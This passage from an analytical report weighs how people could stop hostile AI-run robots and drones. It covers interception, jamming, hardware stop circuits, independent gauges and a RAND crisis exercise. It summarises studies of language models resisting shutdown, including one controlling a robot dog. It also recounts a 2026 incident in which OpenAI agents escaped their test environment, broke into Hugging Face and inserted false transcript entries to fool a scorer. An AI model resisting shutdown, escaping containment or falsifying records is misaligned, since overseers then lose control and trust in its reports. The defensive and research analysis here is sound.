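| High-power microwaves | Electronics anywhere in the machine | Every machine in the beam | Distance, metal shielding |
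| Intrusion by software | Computation | One, or all that share a flaw | Repairing the flaw |

### Guns, nets and interceptor drones

If a bullet takes half a second to travel 300 metres, a drone flying at 20 m/s moves ten metres before the bullet arrives, so the gunner has to aim at where the drone will be. If the drone swerves during that half second with an acceleration of 10 m/s², it ends up ½ × 10 × 0.5² = 1.25 metres from that point, which is enough for the bullet to miss a small drone.

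Guns make up for this by firing many rounds. Delo.ua's *Реактивные "Шахеды" изменяют цену защиты* (2026), an analysis of what interceptions cost, notes that Germany ordered 300,000 rounds for the Gepard, an anti-aircraft gun with a reach of a few kilometres, for €168 million. At €560 a round, a burst of forty costs €22,400. Automated gun turrets in a scheme that lets Ukrainian businesses run their own air defence had destroyed more than 60 targets by late October 2026, but their success rate can't be calculated without a count of misses.

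A net tangles a drone's propellers but leaves its computer running. Net guns have a short range, however. Xie and colleagues assumed a range of nine metres, which a drone flying at 20 m/s covers in less than half a second.

Interceptor drones reach much further. A pilot flies one into the attacking drone or detonates it nearby. According to Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026), they cost $3,000 to $5,000 each. One well-known model, the Sting, can fly at over 300 km/h and has a range of about 25 kilometres, while a winged model has a range of 50. 24 Kanal's *Дроны-перехватчики сбивают почти половину "Шахедов"* quotes a Ukrainian air force officer who credited interceptors with about 40% of all aerial targets destroyed.

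The interceptors' success rate depends on how it is measured. President Zelenskyy said in late 2025 that it was over 60%, but Ukraine's commander-in-chief reported about 6,300 flights and 1,500 drones destroyed for February 2026, or one success in roughly four flights. Both figures could be right if many interceptors never found a target. Even if every flight used up an interceptor, each drone destroyed would cost Ukraine $12,600 to $21,000, less than the roughly $35,000 Russia pays for a Shahed.

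A faster target can escape. If a target has a five-kilometre lead and flies straight away from a 300 km/h interceptor at *v* km/h, the interceptor must fly 5 × 300/(300 − *v*) kilometres to catch it. The distance is 12.5 kilometres if the target flies at 180 km/h, roughly the speed of an ordinary Shahed, and 25 kilometres, the limit of the Sting's range, if it flies at 240 km/h.

Russia has turned to jet-powered Shaheds, and at first they got through much more often. The table shows the share that Ukraine says it stopped. The September figures come from UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"*. The October and November figures come from the Ukrainian General Staff, as reported in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

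| Period in 2026 | Slower drones stopped | Jet-powered drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September | Over 90% | About 55% |
| October | 89% | 66% |
| 22–28 November | 91% | 77% |

The defenders seem to have closed much of the gap within three months. However, the figures come from one side in the war, and the last row covers only a week and counts decoys among the slower drones. Fighter aircraft, as well as interceptor drones, play a key role against the jets, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*, while bad weather and a shortage of missiles limit the defence.

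People who use force also need their own closed loop of sensing and action, because they have to find a target before they can hit it. A Ukrainian drone commander told Military Times, "We just need better radar." Russia fits some drones with infrared spotlights to blind the pilots of interceptor drones. In The Independent's *Ukraine is leveraging its powerful – and cheap – new drone killers for air defence*, the defence analyst Federico Borsari warns against treating interceptors as a complete solution, because they depend on sensors, fast command and skilled operators.

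### Jamming the radio link

A remote-controlled drone relies on its pilot to make decisions. If somebody jams the radio, those decisions no longer reach the drone, even though everything on board still works. A jammer's range depends on its power and on how close the drone is to its pilot. Once the equipment has been bought, jamming each additional drone costs only electricity.

Jamming radio links doesn't affect a machine that can work without one. Pilots in Ukraine control some drones through an optical fibre that unreels behind the drone, often for ten kilometres or more, so radio noise can't reach the commands. A drone that guides itself is also immune, and it has no fibre to snag or break.

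Jamming has made partly autonomous drones common. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes target lock, in which a person picks the target on a screen and the drone keeps steering towards it if the link fails. Some drones can also navigate without GPS by comparing what their cameras see with stored satellite maps. A former drone operator who now analyses the fighting for a Ukrainian regiment said all the systems in use still largely keep a human in the control loop.

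*Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes an official Ukrainian trial of target lock. Each drone flew two kilometres, locked onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and had to hit it after the pilot let go of the controls. Six of seven manufacturers passed. At 20 m/s, a drone would cover the last 500 metres in 25 seconds, so a jammer that protects only the area around the vehicle would act too late.

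To pass, a drone had to hit its target in two of three attempts, so a drone with a 50% hit rate would pass half the time. The ministry also says that hits with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but gives no starting number. In another official trial, reported in LB.ua's *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів* (2026), new attack drones from eight manufacturers flew up to 25 kilometres and hit targets under several kinds of jamming, but only some of them completed every task.

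Armies have reasons to keep drones linked to a pilot. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make a mistake and threaten friendly troops or civilians. A hostile AI might not care about that risk, so the share of battlefield drones that still need a pilot is a poor guide to how many of its machines people could jam.

### Lasers and microwaves

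A laser weapon heats one spot on its target until something there fails. The directed-energy specialist David Stoudt explains in Scientific American's *The Emerging Artificial Intelligence Era Faces a Growing Threat* that most laser weapons fire a continuous beam, which has to stay on that spot. Lasers usually have a longer range than microwave weapons, and cameras and other optical sensors are especially vulnerable to lasers. The US Navy ship *Portland* brought down a small drone with a laser in a May 2020 test, which shows that the method works but not how often.

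A laser shot uses little electricity. A 100-kilowatt beam held for five seconds delivers 0.14 kilowatt-hours, and even if the laser wastes four-fifths of its power, the shot uses only 0.7 kilowatt-hours. Time is a tighter limit. If the laser reaches one kilometre and needs five seconds for each drone, it has 50 seconds to fire on a group approaching at 20 m/s. It can stop ten drones in that time, so if 49 arrive together, 39 get through.

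A microwave weapon can hit a whole group of robots or drones at once. Its very strong pulses, usually shorter than a millionth of a second, enter a machine through its antennas, seams or unshielded wires. They create voltages inside that can disrupt or destroy the electronics, and the effect often outlasts the pulse. Stoudt, who describes this mechanism, has a stake in the subject because he heads a professional society for directed energy, but the mechanism is standard physics.

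The best-known trial of the Leonidas microwave system took place at Camp Atterbury in Indiana on 26 August 2025. Its maker, the US defence contractor Epirus (2025), reported that it disabled all 61 drones that flew against it in five scenarios. In one, an audience member chose which of two neighbouring drones to bring down, and the other kept flying. In another, the beam stopped three drones on the left and then three on the right. In the last, a single pulse disabled 49 drones of two types. Axios' *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025), by the only journalists present, confirms that all 49 went down at once.

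Officials from the US government and nine allied countries watched the demonstration, but the maker, Epirus, had designed it for its guests. Epirus says it optimised the event for viewing and kept within the site's range restrictions, but it gave no distances. Range matters because the power reaching each square metre falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Epirus expects a newer version to more than double the range, which would take more than four times the power with the same beam and target.

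Unmanned Airspace's *Epirus’ Leonidas defeats 49-drone swarm with one electromagnetic burst* mentions a $43.55 million US Army contract that includes two second-generation systems. If the systems accounted for the whole sum, each would cost about $21.8 million. Excluding crew and maintenance, that would be about $21,800 per drone if a system disabled 1,000 drones in its lifetime, or $2,180 if it disabled 10,000.

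Self-guidance protects a drone much less here than it does against jamming. A drone without a radio needs no antenna, which removes one way in, but it still has wires, motors and a computer. Its maker could enclose these in metal, though this would add weight. Stoudt says building such protection in from the start costs much less than adding it later.

### Taking over the onboard computer

An intruder can take control of a robot without damaging it. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, gained full control of the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot, from within Bluetooth range, usually tens of metres at most. The same flaw affected other humanoids and four-legged robots from that manufacturer. Finding a flaw takes skilled work, but once somebody has found it, taking over each additional robot with that flaw requires almost no extra effort, whereas shooting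 robots requires more ammunition for each one.

The G1 was no less secure than most commercial robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call its security the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics. In their *SoK*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici cite an earlier study that found 114 security problems in 15 robot platforms. They also point out that humanoids work in hospitals and public places where anybody can walk up to them.

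People could use such a flaw against a hostile AI only if they acted before the AI fixed or blocked it. An AI that controls a robot's software could repair the flaw, switch off the radio that exposes it, or use it to take over other people's robots. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI agent on the G1's own processor, where it mapped possible routes into the manufacturer's servers. The agent prepared attacks using some of these routes, but the researchers did not let it complete them.

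### A quarter of a second

People take about a quarter of a second to react to something they see. In that time, a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels five metres, so somebody who first notices it four metres away can't begin to duck before it arrives. A shelf-carrying robot moving at 2 metres a second covers only half a metre, so the locked-in worker could usually step aside.

Drone racing directly compares the speed of people and AI, under rules that suit the machine. Pilots wear goggles that show the view from their drone's camera, and both sides fly through the same gates. Kaufmann and others (2023) built Swift, an AI that raced three champion pilots over three laps of a seven-gate course and won 15 of 25 races. They put the delay between sensing and acting at about 40 milliseconds for Swift and 220 for expert pilots. According to Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the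 best humans and set a world record*, these races took place in a controlled laboratory.

In 2025 an autonomous drone from a Delft University of Technology team beat three human pilots, all former world champions, in knockout races on a competition course in Abu Dhabi. The drone, MonoRace, weighed 966 grams and had one forward-facing camera, a motion sensor and a small computer. It used neither GPS nor cameras around the track. Techno-Science's *At 100 km/h, an autonomous FPV drone beats human champions* describes the format, in which the AI teams competed first and the winner then raced the former champions.

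Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* reports that the drone flew two laps around 11 gates in 16.56 seconds, reaching 102 km/h. It sent 500 commands a second to its motors. At top speed, it moved less than six centimetres between commands and would have travelled about seven metres before a person could react.

A human won the next contest, a best-of-nine final in Abu Dhabi in January 2026. MinChan Kim, a world champion from South Korea, raced against an AI drone from the Technology Innovation Institute. The institute's team had already flown the fastest lap of the event, 12.032 seconds, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Kim and the AI drone won four races each. In the ninth, the AI drone hit a gate and couldn't recover, as Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم"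 يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports.

A researcher from the losing team said that the team's drone, unlike Kim, could not recover after a fall. She added that unfamiliar lighting can affect the drone's camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone can make it lose control. Earlier that day, four AI drones had raced each other, and only one finished cleanly. Two hit gates almost immediately, and another spiralled off course.

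The best AI pilots are therefore about as fast as the best human pilots, or faster, but they recover badly when something knocks them off course. That weakness may not last, since the organisers credit software for almost all of the progress since the previous season. The rules also excluded most of what would happen in a fight, such as people closing gates, throwing blankets or hiding behind pillars. A person can't win a contest of reflexes with one of these machines, but may be able to choose a place where it has to slow down, such as a cluttered stairwell.

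### When a cheap swarm exhausts the defence

A defence with *M* interceptors, each of which succeeds with probability *p*, will stop about *Mp* drones on average. For example, 100 interceptors with a 60% success rate will stop about 60 drones. If 200 drones attack, about 140 will get through, however quickly the defenders react.

How long each side can keep fighting depends partly on price. A Patriot missile costs over $3 million, so when Ukraine fires one at a Shahed, it spends about 85 times the drone's price, according to Military Times. Interceptor drones give the defender the cost advantage against Shaheds, but not against the cheapest targets. Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026) prices a basic Molniya, a Russian front-line attack drone, at about $1,500 and the more elaborate Lancet at up to $68,000. If $3,000 interceptors succeed 60% of the time,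 the defender spends an average of $5,000 for each Molniya destroyed.

About a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks are decoys made of foam and plywood. If the defenders can't tell them from real drones, they have to stop three drones for every two real ones, which raises the cost of stopping each real one by half.

An interceptor's price leaves out much of the cost of a successful interception, such as radar and crews. In an example from Delo.ua, a unit uses 200 interceptors at $10,000 each to destroy 100 jet drones and spends another $400,000 on detection, duty shifts and upkeep, so destroying each drone costs $24,000. Spending more than the drone cost can still be worthwhile because of the damage prevented. In another Delo.ua example, a hit does $2 million of damage and an extra layer of defence cuts the chance of a hit from 20% to 15%, which prevents an average of $100,000 of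 damage per attack.

Many drones can get through even when defenders stop most of them. Between 29 October and 4 November 2026, Ukraine's General Staff counted 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones and said its forces had stopped 7,225, or 91%. That left 722, about a hundred a day. Libertad Digital cautions that the count covers only one week and doesn't show which weapons stopped the drones.

Only a state, probably with allies, can sustain a defence on this scale. Delo.ua estimates that Ukraine would need $4.3 billion to $5.1 billion a year to stop about 58,000 long-range drones and 600 missiles. The warehouse operator couldn't pay for anything similar, but it would be fighting only forty robots, which couldn't be replaced quickly. Any AI with few machines and no factory would have the same difficulty replacing its losses.

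### Robots that people have already bought

A hostile AI might not need a factory to build robots if it could take over other people's. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary, which might be a state, a criminal group or an AI acting on its own. They imagine hijacked machines attacking fuel tanks at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while driverless vehicles block roads to stop emergency services getting through.

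The scenario assumes artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and is based on reasoning about current trends rather than a trial. It still raises the problem that there may be too many robots to disable quickly. If a region had 100,000 hijacked robots and its police and soldiers could disable 1,000 a day, disabling them all would take 100 days. Vermeer and colleagues point out that robots and the users of AI tools already far outnumber the US federal workforce, including the armed forces. They prefer to restrict what a robot can do before anyone hijacks it.

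One restriction is to give each robot only as much computing power as its job requires. A hostile AI would have less use for a robot that can't run a large model on board, because it would have to direct the robot over a wireless link, which people can jam. But the MonoRace racing drone flew itself on a tiny computer, so a jammed robot might keep moving well and only stop receiving new plans.

Vermeer and colleagues also suggest letting robots accept updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station. If every robot in a fleet charges once every eight hours, a hostile update would take up to eight hours to reach them all, instead of seconds. In that time, somebody might notice the first robots misbehaving and shut off the chargers.

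Limits on speed and grip strength would make a hijacked robot less dangerous, provided they are built into the motor and not into software that the hijacker controls. The paper also proposes receivers that let authorised people shut robots down by radio, so they would not have to break the machines one at a time. However, an attacker could imitate or block the shutdown signal.

Vermeer and colleagues concede that most of their restrictions have an economic cost. Buyers want general-purpose robots because they can do many things, which would also make them useful to a hijacker. Vermeer and colleagues also expect bans to be hard to enforce, since inspectors can't examine every robot and manufacturers can follow the wording of a rule while avoiding its purpose.

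### Batteries, stairs and spare parts

Some machines stop without anyone attacking them because their batteries run out. A small drone with a 60-watt-hour battery that uses 180 watts to hover stays up for 20 minutes. A bigger battery adds little flight time, because the power needed to hover rises with the drone's weight to the power of 1.5. If the battery makes up half the drone's weight, doubling the battery makes the drone 1.5 times as heavy and increases the power needed by a factor of 1.84, so twice the energy gives only about 9% more flight time.

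If recharging takes an hour, a system needs four such drones to keep one constantly over the same spot. Cold makes this harder, and Ukrainian crews report regular problems with battery endurance in freezing weather. A person who can stay behind a solid door for half an hour may outlast a single drone, but not a system that can rotate several.

Ground robots last longer than drones but can't go everywhere. The forty warehouse robots need a flat floor, so a flight of stairs stops them. Legged robots can climb stairs, but they have more joints that can break. Even if none of its robots could follow the worker onto the stairs, an AI that controls the doors could still lock the worker in the stairwell.

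Damage also accumulates when people break robots faster than the AI can repair them. If people break one warehouse robot an hour and the AI repairs one every four hours, it loses a net three robots every four hours, and all forty are out of action in a little over two days. Russia's front-line drones need no repairs because each one makes a single attack. Shooting them down protects their targets but doesn't make the next attack smaller, because Russia would have used up those drones anyway and its factories keep supplying more.

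## Whether people would notice in time and have a stop that works

Breaking forty warehouse robots one at a time could take days, but a stop circuit could halt them all in seconds. For that to help, someone has to notice the problem and press the stop button early enough, and the button has to work even when the robots' software is hostile.

### Cutting the torque

Engineers worked out how to stop a machine without relying on its software long before anyone worried about hostile AI, because ordinary controllers freeze and crash. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories.

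| Stop category | Power to the motors | Part played by the control software | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | None | Yes |
| 1 | Left on while the machine brakes, then cut | May control the braking | Yes |
| 2 | Left on after the machine has stopped | Holds the machine in position | No |

Many motor drives perform a category 0 stop with a function called safe torque off. In a common type of drive, transistors switch current through the motor's windings in a changing pattern, creating a rotating magnetic field that turns the rotor. Each transistor needs a small signal to turn on, and safe torque off blocks those signals. The computer can keep calculating the pattern, but the motor produces no torque. Two separate channels usually run from the button to the drive, and either can block the signals alone, so one broken part doesn't defeat the stop. Current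 flows through the button's contacts until someone presses it, so a severed wire also stops the machine.

This circuit works the same way whether the software has crashed or is ignoring the button on purpose. Older editions of the standard required hard-wired electromechanical parts for a category 0 emergency stop, while newer ones also allow programmable safety controllers. A programmable controller on the same network as a hostile AI would need protection against tampering as well as faults.

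A machine can keep moving after its torque is cut. If a robot is rolling at 2 m/s and friction slows it at 0.2 m/s², it coasts for 2²/(2 × 0.2) = 10 metres. A category 1 stop, in which the drive brakes the robot before the power goes off, can be much shorter. Braking at 2 m/s² halts the robot within a metre. But if hostile software controls the braking, it can speed the robot up during the delay before the power goes off. With a one-second delay and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the robot would cover three metres under power and reach 4 m/s. It could then coast for another 40 metres, unless it hit something first.

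A spring-loaded brake stops a robot quickly when its power is cut, without relying on its software. Electricity holds the brake open while the robot runs, and the spring closes it when the power goes off. The same kind of brake can hold a goods lift in place when its motor loses power.

### A button that only asks

Suppose the warehouse manager has a tablet with a red "stop all robots" button. Pressing it sends a message to the central AI, which tells each robot to halt. The robots stop in every routine test, but a hostile AI could ignore the message. A red button on the wall has the same weakness if its wire ends at the central computer. An inspector can check whether a stop works independently by having a robot's controller command full speed while somebody presses the button.

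Mobile robots are harder to stop because no cable connects them to the wall. Each can carry its own stop button, but a worker then has to reach a moving robot to press it. A radio stop signal can reach all the robots at once, but the AI could jam it.

A safer design stops the robots when a signal is lost. A transmitter outside the AI's control sends a coded "keep running" message several times a second. If half a second passes without a valid message, a separate receiver on each robot cuts the torque and lets a spring apply the brake. Jamming then stops the robots instead of keeping them moving, and a robot at 2 m/s travels only a metre before the brake starts to act. To keep the robots running, the AI would have to forge the messages, which it can't do if each needs a fresh code and the AI can't reach the key. The drawback is that a faulty radio, or a burglar with a jammer, can also halt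 the warehouse.

Even a perfect stop circuit needs somebody to press the button, and the AI could block the way to it. Stopping the motors also leaves the central computer running, so the AI could still send messages or copy its weights elsewhere.

### The robot dog

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* on shutdown resistance in robots describes tests of what a language model does when it can prevent a shutdown. The model controlled a robot dog and had orders to patrol a room. It saw through the robot's camera and sent it movement commands. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", which would shut the robot down on its next action. In 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials, the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown.

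Ten trials give only a rough idea of how often the model would do this. Three out of ten is consistent with a true rate between about 11% and 60%, and 52 out of 100 with a rate between 42% and 62%. These ranges overlap, so the results don't show that the model behaved differently with a real robot. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced the behaviour in simulation but didn't eliminate it. The shutdown depended on software that the model could reach, so the test is not evidence against a circuit that cuts the motors' power directly.

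There is much more evidence from text-only tests. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models had to solve a series of maths problems, and partway through they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials.

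The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, GPT-5's resistance rate fell to 0% and o3's to 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if its task was unfinished reduced this only to 67%, while telling it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced it to 2%.

Schlatter and colleagues were surprised that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt (the developer's standing orders to the model) than when it was in the user's message. Some models interfered up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that such large differences between companies' models point to choices made in training rather than something inherent in language models.

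### Confused or self-preserving

A Google DeepMind team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in a similar test and found a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The team's paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, argues that the model had conflicting orders, to finish the maths and to accept the shutdown, and that it was unclear which took priority. The team varied the instructions and ran 1,000 trials of each version. They counted the model as complying only if it accepted the shutdown immediately, a stricter test than Palisade's.

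| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Allow a shutdown if a warning comes | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

With the clarified instructions, two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in 500 trials. In a one-week project published by the training organisation BlueDot, a participant repeated part of the work with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 trials with Palisade's original instructions and in none of 100 with clarified ones.

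A model with a perfect score over 1,000 trials could still fail up to about 0.3% of the time. If forty robots each received one stop command a day and resisted at that rate, one would resist about every eight days. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. It also found signs that Gemini identified the test as artificial. In a third of the failures without a warning, the model considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

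A commenter on the Google DeepMind post objected that the models might well see that avoiding shutdown helps them finish their work, but give clear orders more weight. In a simplified version of a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad discusses, an agent expects a result worth *U* if nobody presses the shutdown button and *P* if somebody does. The chance of a press is *g* if the agent leaves the button alone and only *f* if it interferes. Interfering therefore raises the expected value by (*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*), which is positive whenever the agent would rather keep working.

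The theorem assumes that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button. Suppose instead that the agent assigns a penalty *c* to disobeying a clear order. It then interferes only if (*g* − *f*)(*U* − *P*) is greater than *c*. Clearer orders raise *c*, and waiting until the task is finished shrinks *U* − *P*, so both changes that worked for Google DeepMind fit this model. The commenter's worry fits too, because an AI with months of work to lose might have a *U* − *P* large enough that it would interfere despite the same order.

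Thorstad thinks the experiments are weak evidence that an AI would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. They involve one harmless task, and most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models. He also argues that the proposed technical solutions for making agents accept shutdown greatly reduce their performance. A stop circuit avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model.

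Whether an AI ignores a stop command out of confusion or self-preservation matters less to the worker in the warehouse, since the robots would keep moving either way. The worker also didn't write the AI's instructions. The AI's owner may have told it to ship every order by morning and to obey stop commands, without saying which takes priority.

### Gauges the system doesn't control

Operators are unlikely to press a stop button if their screens look normal. Stuxnet, the worm that reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, changed the speed of centrifuges until many of them failed, while sending recordings of normal readings to the control room. The operators had the authority to shut the plant down, but their information came through computers that the worm had taken over. Outside analysts estimate that Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges.

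A person who sees a plant only through its own instruments can't use them to find out whether they are accurate. Suppose there is a 1% chance on any given day that something is wrong in the warehouse's cold store. If a hostile AI always makes the screen look normal, the manager should still put that chance at 1% after checking the screen, no matter how often they look.

The remedy is to take a measurement that doesn't pass through the system. Suppose faults occur on 1% of days, and the manager hangs up a thermometer with its own battery and display that detects 90% of faults and gives a false alarm on 5% of good days. One alarm then raises the chance of a real fault from 1% to (0.01 × 0.9)/(0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 15%. If a second gauge with the same accuracy also gives an alarm, the chance rises to about 77%, provided the two gauges' errors are independent.

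The system's own sensors can't give people an independent check if the AI controls what people see of them, even if the AI has cross-checked every reading. An electricity meter that the power company reads can. If the AI reports that all forty robots are parked and fully charged, but the building is using far more power than its lights and coolers need, somebody should go and look. An independent gauge also has to measure the right thing, since an electricity meter wouldn't show that a door was locked.

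AI systems can also falsify the records of their own conduct. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false entries that the agents had inserted. The entries were small, and the agents meant them to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would check how they had solved their tasks. The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

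### Alarms and delays at OpenAI

The same incident shows how long people can take to notice and stop an AI system. The table combines dates from an OpenAI technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time, an OpenAI team observes disallowed access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm; on-call staff advise that the test doesn't have to stop |
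| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken over an internal software server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model is behind it |
| 19 July | A new alarm goes off at 12:03 UTC; staff start stopping the tests at 17:37 |
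| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and starts to contain them |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of internal models involved, including a version it had overlooked |

The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI took more than 11 days to start stopping the tests. An alarm on 19 July alerted OpenAI only five and a half hours before it did so. A faster stop button would therefore have saved only those hours, during which the agents gained further control of OpenAI's own systems. The break-in at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. Wijk and colleagues independently reconstructed what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but they didn't check OpenAI's account of its response.

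The alarm on 27 June came early enough, and the staff who investigated it traced the activity to the right test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Unlike Wiener's factory owner, who would have stopped production had he known enough, OpenAI kept going when it had some of the information it needed.

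The cost of a false alarm can make it look reasonable not to stop the system. Stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real, multiplied by the loss that stopping would prevent, is greater than the cost of stopping. If a stop costs $50,000 and could prevent a $5 million loss, it is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 1%. However, the person on call immediately sees the cost of stopping and may know little about the possible loss, especially when it would fall on another company.

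OpenAI's response in early July also shows that blocking a system's route doesn't necessarily stop the system. Staff replaced the compromised server and closed the weaknesses they had found, but agents found another way onto the internet within about a day of the tests resuming. After the 19 July alarm, OpenAI stopped the tests themselves, blocked new ones and later shut down the models. These measures worked much better, though the agents were running on OpenAI's own computers, and the company still didn't find the last active version from that family of models until 29 July.

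People also couldn't have kept up with the agents by reading what they wrote. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues. At ten seconds each, reading them all would take one person eight days without sleep. Hugging Face detected the attack within days, with the help of AI that sorts its security alerts. It then used AI to analyse the attackers' log in hours instead of the usual days.

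Safeguards on commercial AI models blocked that analysis because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Defenders who plan to use AI against an attack should therefore test beforehand whether its safeguards will allow the work.

Even after OpenAI found the problem, it didn't immediately connect the problem with the attack that Hugging Face had disclosed. It made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

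### Doubt about the attacker

For four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, nobody had established, publicly or privately, whose AI had carried it out. The delay did little diplomatic harm in this case, but Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, says there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise explored that kind of crisis. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months in 2025, for two hours each time. The 50 people who played the National Security Council included former senior officials, serving civil servants and policy analysts.

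In the first half, somebody has attacked driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, similar attacks are under way in other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

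The participants' plans in the first half depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They couldn't prepare to confront China and work with it at the same time, so a wrong guess could alienate China when they needed its help.

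The participants also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, so that people could start before identifying the attacker. These included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But the participants doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or whether their owners could switch them off selectively. Some suggested that shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines, because an attacker might control the software.

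The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want to know than of what would happen. RAND's researchers wrote the scenario, including how far the AI had spread, and told the participants after a week who the attacker was. In the real incident, linking the agents to the break-in took nine days from its start, even though OpenAI owned the agents and their logs. An AI trying to frame another country could make identifying the attacker take longer.

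In two of the runs, participants discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying machines that might be dangerous, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. They didn't reach an agreement in either run.

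## Whether destroying the hardware destroys the system

Civilians who smashed dangerous robots would protect the people nearby, but they might barely affect the AI that controlled the robots. In the warehouse whose AI runs remotely, a crew with sledgehammers could wreck all forty robots in an afternoon. The robots would no longer endanger anyone in the building, but the AI would still control the locks and lifts. The instance in the data centre would also keep running its other warehouses, and it could control any replacement robots the owner delivered.

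### What each loss costs the system

| What people destroy | What the system loses | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| A robot's body | Sensing and movement in one place | Another robot with the same software |
| A computer | Every instance on it, and any file with no copy elsewhere | A suitable computer and a stored copy of the weights |
| A running instance | Its current work and anything it hasn't saved | A restart from the weights |
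| Saved notes and records | What it has learned since training, such as who opposes it | A backup |
| Access rights, such as passwords | Control of the devices that require them | New or stolen passwords |
| The last copy of the weights | The model itself | Training a new model |

Replacing a digital key can be more effective than destroying a machine. The remote AI can open the warehouse doors only because the door controller accepts its key. If the operator replaces that key, the AI immediately loses control of the doors, even though its weights and instances are intact. To regain control, it would have to steal the new key or trick an employee into handing it over.

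A restarted instance has the same skills as the old one, but without the saved notes it has no record of which doors it locked or of anyone trying to stop it. Whether that makes it safe depends on why the old instance turned hostile. A clean restart might end the problem if the cause was a particular order or a false message, but if it was something in the system's training, the new instance would probably turn hostile too.

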